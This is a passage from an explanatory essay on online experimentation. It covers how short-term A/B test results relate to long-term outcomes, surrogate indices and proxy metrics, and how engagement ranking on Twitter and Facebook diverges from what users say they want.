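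Pandora could detect the effect of advertising on listening because it had so many listeners. Each of the nine groups had about 1.8 million, and the heaviest advertising reduced listening by less than 3% relative to the control group. A company with 100,000 users in each group could run the same experiment for 21 months and learn very little.

Evidence from Yahoo also suggests that annoying ads have lasting effects. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* uses three natural experiments, in which researchers did not choose who saw intrusive ads on Yahoo's front page. People who saw the ads produced up to 6% less traffic, and the reduction continued over 60 days.

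Other experiences have little lasting effect. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) found that personalized podcast recommendations had large effects on listening during a 2019 Spotify experiment, but that these shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. The follow-up works like Google's post-period and shows that the recommendations increased listening while they were on the screen without creating a habit. It does not show that the effect would have faded if Spotify had left the recommendations in place. Spotify also briefly removed that row of podcasts from the app after the test, which makes the later months harder to interpret.

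### When the size is wrong but the sign is right

At Pandora, more ads reduced listening in both the first and last months of the experiment. An analyst who checked only the direction of the effect would conclude that a short test was sufficient, but whether it was depends on how the company uses the measured effect.

Suppose the recipe app has a million subscribers who each pay $50 a year, and a food brand offers a flat $600,000 a year to place its recipes in the search results. Losing 1% of subscribers would cost the app $500,000 a year, so the deal makes money as long as it drives away fewer than 1.2% of them.

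In a month-long test, the sponsored recipes reduce the number of subscribers by 0.5%. That would cost $250,000 a year and leave a profit of $350,000, so the team accepts the deal. If the effect then triples, as it did at Pandora, the app loses 1.5% of its subscribers, which costs $750,000 a year and turns the profit into a $150,000 loss. The decision was wrong even though the test correctly showed that the recipes would drive people away.

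Testing more users would have narrowed the 95% interval around 0.5%, but the interval does not account for how the effect will change after the test.

An error in the size of an effect, even a threefold one, matters mainly when the estimate is close to the point where the decision would change. For Pandora, one more ad per hour was a 28% increase over the normal schedule, so even with the full 2.1% loss in listening time, the service would have played roughly 25% more ads in total. Heavier advertising also led more people to buy the ad-free subscription. An extra ad might still have been a bad idea, for instance if advertisers paid less for it, but correcting the estimated listening loss from 0.7% to 2.1% would probably not have changed the decision.

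Short-term tests can also overstate the value of features whose effects shrink over time. Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new inside, for more than a year. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the badges at first raised daily users by 7%, but the effect later fell to 2.5%. They were still worth having, but if Pinterest had been choosing between badges and an idea with a steady effect of 4%, an early test would have wrongly favored the badges. A company that added up the first-month results of many such features would also expect far more growth than it got.

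### When the sign is wrong

Several of the known reversals concern the quality of what a platform shows. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe two of them, and Sigerson and colleagues add a third:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some penalties for low-quality posts from a random group's feed | Activity up on most metrics after one month, for example 0.4% more posts seen | Activity down after two years |
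| YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only the notifications it judged relevant | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |

Facebook called the first of these its "minimum integrity holdout", using "integrity" to mean its work against harmful and low-quality content. The most important penalties were on clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to display advertising. People click on such posts, so removing the penalties raised activity at first. Presumably users then slowly learned that their feed was less worth opening. The other two changes had the opposite pattern, as YouTube and Facebook gave up some clicks immediately and gained users' trust later. In all three cases, a two-week test judged on activity would have favored the worse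 version.

The evidence for these cases is thinner than for Pandora. The one-month Facebook result comes from an internal company document, and the two-year result from a book published in 2023. The YouTube figures come from an employee quoted in another book. Neither account of the Facebook holdout gives the size of the later decline, and Facebook presumably kept changing its feed during those two years, so the comparison may reflect those changes as well as the original penalties. Still, the same pattern appeared at two companies and in both directions, which makes coincidence less likely.

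Bing's experiment is better documented, and its results reversed less clearly than its reputation suggests. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes how Bing deliberately gave worse search results to about half of 2.2 million users for 47 days in early 2011. Bing used an older ranking algorithm, which changed at least one of the top 10 results for almost every query, although many common searches kept the same top three.

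Sessions per user, the measure that Bing adopted after its ranking bug, rose for the first three days and then declined. The decline became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. The early rise was never significant, so it may have been noise. Song and colleagues therefore showed that a one-week test would have missed the harm to sessions, but not that it would have shown a benefit. The harm was small even by the end. People shown worse results searched on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 in the control group, and there was no sign that more of them had abandoned Bing.

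Other metrics changed on the first day. People needed more distinct queries per session (3.66 compared with 3.57), and the query success rate, the share of queries that led to a click and a stay of more than 30 seconds, dropped. A team watching the success rate would have known within a day that the results were worse, without the two-week test that a team watching sessions needed.

Airbnb found that short and long pricing tests can show effects with opposite signs, even when customers learn nothing during the test. It calls the cause *lead-day bias*, after the lead days between booking and arrival. For example, an algorithm might charge more than before for early bookings and less for late ones. When the test begins, rooms still empty for the coming weekend have been offered for months at the old, lower early price, and now they get the new last-minute discount too. The algorithm therefore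 seems to fill more rooms than it would if it had also set the early price. The bias disappears only when the test has run long enough to cover the whole booking period. Airbnb's pricing tests typically last about four months.

### How rare reversals are

According to Sigerson and colleagues, most of the 26 experts at the workshop did not consider reversals of sign between short-term and long-term results a prevalent concern. The experts thought that publications overstate how often reversals happen because they are more interesting to read about. They named three areas where a reversal is more likely: changes to content quality or relevance, pricing tests with lead-day bias, and "hyper monetization" in games, where a company gets more money out of its players until they leave.

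Some public evidence supports relying on short-term results. Microsoft's experimenters looked for a test in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other, and found none. Google has reported that short-term effects usually have the same direction as long-term effects, and at Netflix the launch decision after two weeks nearly always matched the decision after two months. But two months is not very long. At Pandora, the effect at that point was only about a third of its final size. Microsoft's standard could also miss long-term harm, because sessions per user moves so little that a change could slightly reduce it for years without producing a significant result.

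Ranking posts by predicted engagement, the best-known use of short-term metrics, also works over the long term if the goal is to keep people using the product. Cunningham and colleagues collected tests in which platforms gave some users a feed ordered mostly by date instead. In one Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after 10 days and still falling when the test ended. In a later test, it was an average of 20% lower on Facebook and 10% lower on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a group on a chronological feed from 2016, and years later those users were still seeing about 38% fewer posts a day. The platforms' normal feeds use much besides engagement predictions, so the tests do not isolate the effect of engagement ranking, but they show no sign that the short-term gain in use later reverses.

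The workshop's conclusion came from a set of propositions that the organizers drafted beforehand, based on published results and their own experience. Participants spent eight hours discussing and revising the propositions, and continued to refine the wording afterwards. The organizers tried to attach public evidence to each proposition but could not always do so.

This procedure can reveal knowledge that companies would never publish in detail. Participants have seen the results of many private experiments, and people from 15 platforms would probably not have agreed that reversals are rare if they happened all the time. But the procedure does not produce a rate. Nobody counted experiments under a common definition of "long-term", so "rare" could mean one in 50 or one in 1,000. Most participants also work for companies that depend on short tests, and they were reacting to statements that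 somebody else had written. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on this question remains scarce.

A low overall rate of reversals, where the long-term effect has the opposite sign to the short-term one, can also hide a high rate in an important group of tests. If 50 of 1,000 tests change content quality, and 20% of those reverse compared with 0.5% of the rest, about 15 tests will reverse, or 1.5% of the total. The company as a whole can reasonably trust the signs of its short-term results, but the team that works on content quality will get one in five wrong if it relies on them.

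Companies have more evidence about whether early gains last than about whether early losses do, because of how they choose which experiments to continue. Long tests are expensive, so companies reserve them mostly for important changes. Teams usually stop an ordinary test early if its effect is very large in either direction, and they are especially quick to stop one that looks harmful. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos and Facebook's reduction in notifications both began with a loss. A team that followed its dashboard would have cancelled either change within weeks and never seen the loss reverse.

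## How companies predict long-term value from short-term metrics

A company cannot run every test for a year, but it has records of earlier users that cover both their first weeks and whether they stayed. It can use these records to estimate how early behavior relates to later outcomes, then forecast a long-term outcome from a two-week result. The best-known method is the *surrogate index*, a prediction of a long-term outcome computed from several short-term metrics. The name comes from medicine, where researchers use quick measures such as tumor size as surrogates for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to combine several surrogates into one forecast and what has to be true for the forecast to be right.

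### From two weeks to a year

Suppose the recipe app's team wants to know how the row of suggested dishes will affect the share of subscribers who stay for a year. It starts with old records and fits a model that predicts whether each person stayed. The inputs are two weeks of behavior and any traits that the product cannot change, such as how the person pays. Say the fitted formula is

chance of staying = 0.46 + 0.01 × recipe views + 0.04 × active days + 0.10 if the subscriber pays by the year

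The team then applies the formula to everyone in the new test. Users with the old home screen averaged 4.00 recipe views and 5.00 active days, and 40% of them paid by the year, so their average predicted chance of staying is 74.00%. Users with the new screen averaged 4.12 views and 5.01 active days, which raises the predicted chance to 74.16%. The estimated long-term effect is the difference of 0.16 percentage points, or 1,600 more subscribers staying out of a million.

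Payment plans drop out of the difference because they are equally common in both groups. Because the formula is linear, the forecast is the sum of each short-term effect times its coefficient: 0.01 × 0.12 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0016. The team uses these coefficients, instead of its own opinion, to decide how many recipe views are worth one active day.

In general, let W be the version a user gets (0 for old, 1 for new), S the short-term metrics, X the traits and Y the long-term outcome. The index is μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], the average outcome among past users with metrics s and traits x. The estimated long-term effect is

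E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0]

where both averages are over users in the new test.

### What the forecast assumes

Athey and colleagues' method requires three assumptions. In the table, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", S(0) and S(1) are the metrics a user would have under each version, Y(0) and Y(1) are the corresponding values of Y, and P indicates whether a user comes from the old records or the new test.

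| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)), given X, in the test | Apart from recorded traits, only chance determines who gets which version |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y, given S and X, in the test | Among users with the same metrics and traits, those on the new version are no more or less likely to stay |
| Comparability | P ⊥ Y, given S and X | The same metrics and traits go with the same outcomes in the old records and in the test |

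An A/B test guarantees the first assumption. Surrogacy is much harder to satisfy, because the change's whole effect on long-term value has to pass through the short-term metrics. Software changes usually stay in place after the test, so the row of dishes will still be on the home screen in month ten, when it may please or annoy people in ways that two weeks of data could not show. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) cite this continued exposure as a common reason for surrogacy to fail.

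Surrogacy can fail even when the short-term metrics carry a change's whole effect on the long-term outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this happens if an unrecorded factor influences both short-term and long-term behavior. On a recipe app, for instance, people with free evenings open more recipes and also keep their subscriptions longer. If the app adds suggestions that lead people to open more recipes, the extra views do not make anyone more loyal, so a formula that predicts retention from views overestimates the effect of the suggestions.

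Athey and colleagues use advertising to illustrate how comparability can fail. Suppose a company learns that people who click on its informative ads often buy the product, and then tests a clickbait ad. The new ad gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so the old relationship between clicks and purchases overstates its sales. Adding time spent on the website to the index would reduce the error, since uninterested visitors presumably leave quickly. Reducing this kind of error is the main argument for using several metrics.

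The team cannot check surrogacy with the data it has, because nobody in the old records saw the new version and the test has not yet run long enough to show the outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore used a completed randomized trial from Riverside, California, which began offering welfare recipients help with finding work in the late 1980s. Researchers followed the participants for nine years and found that the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set the later Riverside results aside, fitted an index on data from three other California sites, and applied it to the first 18 months in Riverside. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. The average effect in those 18 months was 11.7 points, nearly twice the nine-year average, because the program's effect later faded.

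With only three months of data, however, the index gave 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues could tell that 18 months was enough because they already knew the long-term result, but a company with a new product would have to guess how much data it needed. They suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. One candidate is the index in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), whose estimates became indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue after the first month.

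An index also gives more precise estimates than measuring the outcome directly, but that precision can be misleading. With 100,000 users in each group, the recipe app's retention measured after a year would have a standard error of about 0.20 points. The index's would be roughly 0.09, because it leaves out reasons for cancelling that are unrelated to recipe views or active days. Sigerson and colleagues warn that the resulting confidence interval does not account for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

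### When the proxy rises and the goal falls

A surrogate fails worst when it predicts the wrong sign for a change's effect on the goal. In what statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*, a change raises the proxy and the proxy is positively correlated with the goal, yet the change lowers the goal.

Suppose 40% of the recipe app's subscribers are keen cooks and 60% are casual ones. A designer replaces plain dish names with teasers such as "You won't believe what's in this soup". Each subscriber opens one more recipe, but the teasers annoy them, and both groups become two percentage points less likely to stay.

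| | Views, old titles | Stay a year, old titles | Views, teasers | Stay a year, teasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen cooks (40%) | 8 | 90% | 9 | 88% |
| Casual cooks (60%) | 3 | 60% | 4 | 58% |
| All subscribers | 5 | 72% | 6 | 70% |

In the old records, keen cooks open five more recipes than casual ones and are 30 percentage points more likely to stay. An index fitted on views alone would therefore add six points to predicted retention for each extra view. It would forecast a rise from 72% to 78%, but retention actually falls to 70%.

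An analyst who rechecked the correlation after the release would find nothing wrong. Among people who see the teasers, each extra view still goes with six more points of retention. This is because keen cooks view more and stay longer than casual cooks, and the teasers did not turn anyone into a keen cook.

If the team had recorded how keen each subscriber was, and views made no difference among equally keen people, the forecast would drop from six points to zero. That would be closer, but it would still miss the two-point loss caused by annoyance, which the number of views doesn't reflect. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, describe the same pattern in general terms, in which people who click more may also be more likely to convert into customers, while changes that make a product more "click-baity" reduce conversions.

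### Comparing past tests instead of past users

A company with many finished tests can avoid comparing keen users with casual ones by treating each test as one data point, made up of the change's effects on a short-term metric and on the long-term one. In a test of the teasers, views would go up and retention would go down, and enough tests like it would lower the estimated value of a view. The experts at the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues preferred this approach where possible, but few companies have enough long tests. Fitting an index this way takes at least as many tests as the index has metrics, and usually many more.

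Choosing metrics for such an index is difficult mainly because the ones that respond quickly tend to be the worst at predicting long-term effects. Zito and colleagues measured this at Google, using 70 candidate metrics and more than 300 tests of a recommendation system. They calculated each metric's *sensitivity*, the share of tests in which it changed significantly, and the correlation between the tests' short-term effects on the metric and their later effects on daily active users. The more sensitive metrics generally had lower correlations. Daily active users measured early in the test had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity.

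Zito and colleagues therefore looked for weighted combinations of metrics that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other combination does better on one of the two properties without doing worse on the other. In more than 500 later tests, the combination they chose was 8.5 times as sensitive as the early count of daily users. Where the later effect on daily users was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the early count. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction in these tests, and did so in under 1% of tests in other analyses. However, "long-term" here meant the last week of a 30-day test, which is too early to reveal effects like those of Pandora's advertising.

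Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine sensitivity and faithfulness in one number. Their *proxy quality* is the correlation between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term metric:

quality = alignment / √(1 + noise / signal)

Alignment is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics. Noise is the variance of the error in measuring the proxy's effect, and signal is the variance of the proxy's true effects across tests. Noise shrinks as a test gets larger, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Here is a hypothetical comparison of two metrics:

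| | Clicks | Active days |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Noise / signal in a small test | 0.25 | 8 |
| Quality in the small test | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Quality with 16 times as many users | 0.50 | 0.73 |

A team with the small test should judge it on clicks, even though clicks track long-term value much less closely than active days do. If the test had 16 times as many users, the team should use active days instead.

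Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this on 307 tests of a recommendation system, using three metrics picked by experts at Google. One metric changed significantly in 37% of tests but often disagreed with the long-term metric. Another agreed with it much better but changed significantly in only 6% of tests. A combination whose weights varied with the size of the test changed significantly in 18% of tests and had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric.

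A quality of 0.30 is low. If effects follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the measured proxy and the true long-term effect have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π, which is about 60% here. The average test in this collection therefore only weakly indicates which way the long-term metric will go. Even the best available proxy can be wrong very often about small changes. However, the many tests with effects close to zero matter little either way, and agreement is better on the clear results that teams mostly act on.

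### Errors that two metrics share

Comparing tests can show a clear relationship between measured effects on short-term and long-term metrics even when nothing tested had any effect. Suppose a company runs 100 tests in which the two versions are identical. Chance will put slightly more keen users in the treatment group in some tests and in the control group in others. Keen users click more and stay longer, so the tests with the highest measured effect on clicks will also tend to have the highest measured effect on retention.

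This is *correlated measurement error*, and it can hide a harmful relationship. The slope of retention effects against click effects is their covariance divided by the variance of the click effects, and the noise adds to both. Say the true effects on clicks have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.2 with the true effects on retention, so changes that raise clicks tend to lower retention. If the noise has a variance of 1 and a covariance of +0.6, the measured slope is

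(−0.2 + 0.6) / (1 + 1) = +0.2

The true slope is −0.2. Running more tests of the same size does not help, because each has the same kind of error. Quadrupling the users in each test divides the noise terms by four and gives an estimated slope of −0.04, which has the right sign but is still too close to zero.

Bibaut and colleagues found this error at Netflix. Across 96 comparisons, the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50% steeper when they kept only a million users from each test than when they kept 15 million. Their simplest correction is to subtract the noise terms, which a large company can estimate very accurately from the variation between individual users. In the example, this recovers (0.4 − 0.6) / (2 − 1) = −0.2. In the Netflix data, it reduced the typical bias by about 63%. Another remedy is to split each test's users at random into two halves and compare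 the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on retention in the other. The halves contain different users, so their errors are unrelated.

Even with the right slope, a proxy becomes riskier as tests grow. A change with no effect on the goal usually has some real effect on the proxy, and a larger test is more likely to detect it. If these effects are positive as often as negative, tests with unlimited users would lead a company to approve half of the changes that don't affect the goal. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) shows this in simulations. When a company can measure the goal during the test, but only imprecisely, the paper proposes judging the test on a weighted average of the proxy and the goal, with more weight on the goal in larger tests.

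Chou applied the method to a Netflix program that aims to increase plays of titles and uses clicks as the proxy. Based on 15 past tests, clicks should get all the weight when a test has fewer than about two million users per group. At five million, the usual size, clicks get 52% and plays 48%. At 25 million, plays get about 90%. At every size, the blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone, and clicks alone did better than plays alone, even though plays are the goal.

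Hartog and colleagues use past tests differently. Their method takes the daily treatment effects from the first 20 days of a new test, finds earlier tests that developed similarly, and predicts the effect on day 55 from what happened in those. If a new feature's effect is already fading, the forecast comes from earlier features whose effects also faded. The method doesn't assume that a feature affects long-term outcomes only through users' early behavior. In data from 196 tests at the delivery company DoorDash, it outperformed versions of the surrogate index that also rely on daily averages. A change unlike anything the company has tested before would have no good match.

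### Netflix's 200 tests

The *autosurrogate* is a simpler method than these. It uses the short-term effect on a metric to estimate the long-term effect on the same metric. Some companies multiply the short-term effect by a conversion factor or give some days more weight than others. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes how Netflix compared an autosurrogate of this kind with measured long-term results in tests of 1,098 new versions of personalization algorithms. For each version, a linear formula used the first 14 daily values of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. The forecast and the 63-day measurement led to the same conclusion (better, worse or no significant difference) about 95% of the time.

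For comparison, a formula that always predicted "no difference" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the two-month results showed no significant difference. The results for successful changes are more informative. For every 100 versions that were significantly better after two months, the forecast would have identified 65 and also approved about 17 others that had no significant benefit. It never approved a version that turned out to be significantly worse.

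Zhang and colleagues argue that the speed of two-week tests is worth missing 35 of 100 winners. A company would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed winners, and it can run up to four times as many two-week tests as two-month tests in the same period. The argument assumes that the company has enough further ideas of the same quality and that testing them costs little. It also treats two months as the long term.

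An autosurrogate is hard to beat partly because the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average. It also avoids converting one kind of behavior into another, the most doubtful step in other indices. People can also understand it, whereas the experts at the workshop distrusted elaborate indices because teams want to know why their score dropped, and the reason is rarely clear from a model with dozens of inputs.

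An autosurrogate does not work for some goals. Travel bookings are too rare to measure in a week, and a one-week test cannot measure how many people use a product at least once a month. Early revenue is unreliable when a company earns it by making the product worse. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (Schamroth, Gat Kahlon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test at the advertising company Perion that put display ads on a search homepage. After 14 days, total revenue per user was 2.2% higher with the ads, and developers began preparing the release. After 90 days, the total was 2.0% lower, because users who saw the ads brought in about 6% less than the others between day 14 and day 90.

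The decline was visible early in the trend. Schamroth and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's daily results and extended it forward. In 123 Perion tests, the ordinary 14-day result correctly predicted which version would be ahead after 60 days 91% of the time, compared with 97% for the extended curve. The difference is seven tests, but the curve required no extra data.

### How teams break an index, and how to check one

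An index that predicted long-term value well in past tests can stop predicting it once teams try to raise the index. A workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues an example. Suppose earlier tests show that changes that bring more people back on day 7 also lead more people to use the product on day 60. A team can then raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, even if this doesn't increase the number of people using the product on day 60.

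If each extra point of day-7 return went with half a point of day-60 use in earlier tests, and the notifications raise day-7 return by four points, the index will forecast a two-point gain in day-60 use. That forecast is unreliable because people in the earlier tests came back when the product had become more useful to them, whereas now they come back because a notification prompted them. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Fitting the original index more carefully would not have prevented it, because nobody had tried the notifications when the company collected the data.

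Even if a team doesn't cheat, picking the ideas that score best on an index favors those the index overvalues. An index can also go wrong when a team uses it for a different kind of change from those it was built on, for instance when it applies weights from notification tests to a ranking algorithm. Google refits its proxy every five or six months, according to Zito and colleagues. That keeps the weights current, but if the newer tests are as short as the old ones, refitting cannot show that the proxy no longer predicts long-term value.

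To find out whether an index of short-term metrics predicts the long-term effect of a product change, a company has to run some tests long enough to observe that effect. Only those tests provide data on both the change and its long-term result. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement on this. They also report that a few long tests are enough to evaluate an index but far too few to build one.

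Even so, one long test may not show whether a forecast was right. The row of suggested dishes was forecast to raise retention by 0.16 points, but a year-long test with 100,000 users in each group would measure retention only to within about 0.4 points either way, so it could not distinguish that gain from no effect. Zito and colleagues recommend checking many launches together, with a holdout group that receives none of the changes the company approved using the same proxy. If 25 launches each had a forecast of 0.16 points, the total would be 4 points, ten times the margin of error. If the users who got all 25 turned out to be only 2.5 points more likely to stay, the company would know that the total gain was more than a third below the forecast, partly because it had picked the luckiest results, but not which launches had fallen short.

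## What clicks and time spent do not show about what people want

All the checks described so far compare an early measure of use with a later one. If people are still using a product a year later, the company concludes that the early numbers were right. But people can keep using something they wish they used less, and a product can harm people who never open it. The company would find neither problem in its usage data, however long it waited.

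### Staying longer and benefiting less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models an online platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how much they consume. The paper opens with a considerate party host in the same position, who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that the host would put the bowl somewhere else.

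Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if it likes an item, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self gets to decide whether to leave only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. Four numbers describe the situation:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested |
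| W | Value of what the user could be doing elsewhere instead of viewing one item |
| q | Chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more |
| p | Chance that an item tempts the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness" |

A visit has two phases. Until the reflective self has had enough, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The user then stays until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring no benefit and cost W each. In total,

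items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p increases the number of items viewed and reduces the net benefit. The reflective self anticipates this and doesn't open the app if the net benefit would be negative.

Suppose W is 1 and v is 1.6. A company starts with content that never tempts the impulsive self and then tries two different changes:

| Version | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
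|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 6/7 | 0 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Content that is harder to put down | 4/5 | 2/3 | 7 | 1.0 |

An A/B test judged on items viewed would show the same 40% gain for both changes, although one helps users and the other removes two-thirds of their benefit. A year-long holdout would not distinguish them either, since users in the last row keep coming back because a visit is still worth slightly more to them than staying away. If the company keeps raising p, viewing climbs to eight items per visit, but users quit entirely once p passes 3/4. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and it would baffle a company that had seen only growth until then.

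Under this model, companies need not avoid everything tempting, because items that are hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 1.6 + 0.8p. The net benefit then rises from 3.0 at p = 0 to 4.0 at p = 0.5, and falls after that. It reaches zero at about p = 0.87, where viewing peaks at 11.5 items. Until p reaches 0.5, a company that raises it to increase viewing also increases the net benefit to users.

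This is a theoretical argument without data. It assumes that the reflective self's wishes are what the user really wants, and that users can judge in advance whether a visit will be worthwhile. Under those assumptions, it shows that a company cannot tell good growth from bad by the length of visits alone. The company needs other information, and asking users is an obvious way to get it.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

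Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, surveyed 806 Twitter users in the United States. Over two weeks in February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for each person, keeping them hidden during collection. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

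The comparison matters because some people choose to follow angry accounts. Their feeds would be angry under any algorithm, so a study that only counted angry tweets would blame the ranking for the users' own choices. Here both sets reflect whom the person follows, and the difference shows what the ranking adds. The effects are in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological tweets:

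| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

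Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen without it. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service. A team that looked only at those tests would have had no reason to suspect a problem with political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, by keeping the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, hostility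 fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. That improvement required a judgment about what is good for political debate that users had not expressed in their ratings.

The study has several weaknesses. Twenty tweets is a small pool, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats, and they rated every tweet, although they would normally scroll past many. The change in how they felt about political opponents may not last. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which a different feed had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

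A later study found a similar mismatch with a different method. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), researchers surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values and found that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. People often reply to things that annoy them, and the algorithm treats a reply as a sign of interest.

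### How Facebook replaced time spent with something better

Facebook had already tried to solve this problem with a better metric. In January 2018, it reorganized its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mosseri, then the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that people would see more posts from friends and family, more posts that started conversations, and fewer from publishers and businesses.

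*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describes two motives. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall as a result. The documents also show that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually leave.

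To see what the change did, it helps to know how such a feed works. In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (2018), Mosseri explains that Facebook predicts how likely a user is to comment on a post, share it and so on, and combines the predictions into a relevancy score. Twitter later became the first major platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. The core of it is a weighted sum:

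score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …

Each P is the probability that the user will take a given action on the post. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Models learn the probabilities from past behavior, but the company sets the weights. The weights are hard to interpret on their own, because a rare action needs a larger weight to make a noticeable difference to the score.

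In 2018, Facebook's point system gave a like one point. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* reports that a reshare or a reaction such as "Love" or "Angry" earned five points, a comment earned 15, and a comment or reshare with a photo, video or link earned 30. Hagey and Horwitz add that Facebook multiplied the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

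Here is how two hypothetical posts would fare if the points served directly as weights:

| Action | Weight | Chance for a photo of a friend's dinner | Chance for a political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Reaction | 5 | 2% | 6% |
| Comment | 15 | 1% | 4% |
| Reshare | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| **Score** | | **0.50** | **1.10** |

The insult gets more than twice the photo's score, even though people are only a quarter as likely to like it. More than half of its score comes from predicted comments, and the formula does not distinguish a comment that congratulates a friend from one that tells a stranger to shut up. Facebook's researchers noted in a 2019 internal report, described by CBS News, that users who commented to complain about a post did not know the algorithm would count this as meaningful engagement and show them more posts like it.

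The change succeeded by the company's usual measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed. In tests from August 2018, the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users considered posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, according to one memo. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

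### The publishers' response

Publishers and political parties soon changed what they posted. In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. One example was BuzzFeed's list "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, the company's posts about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

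In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the new algorithm had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

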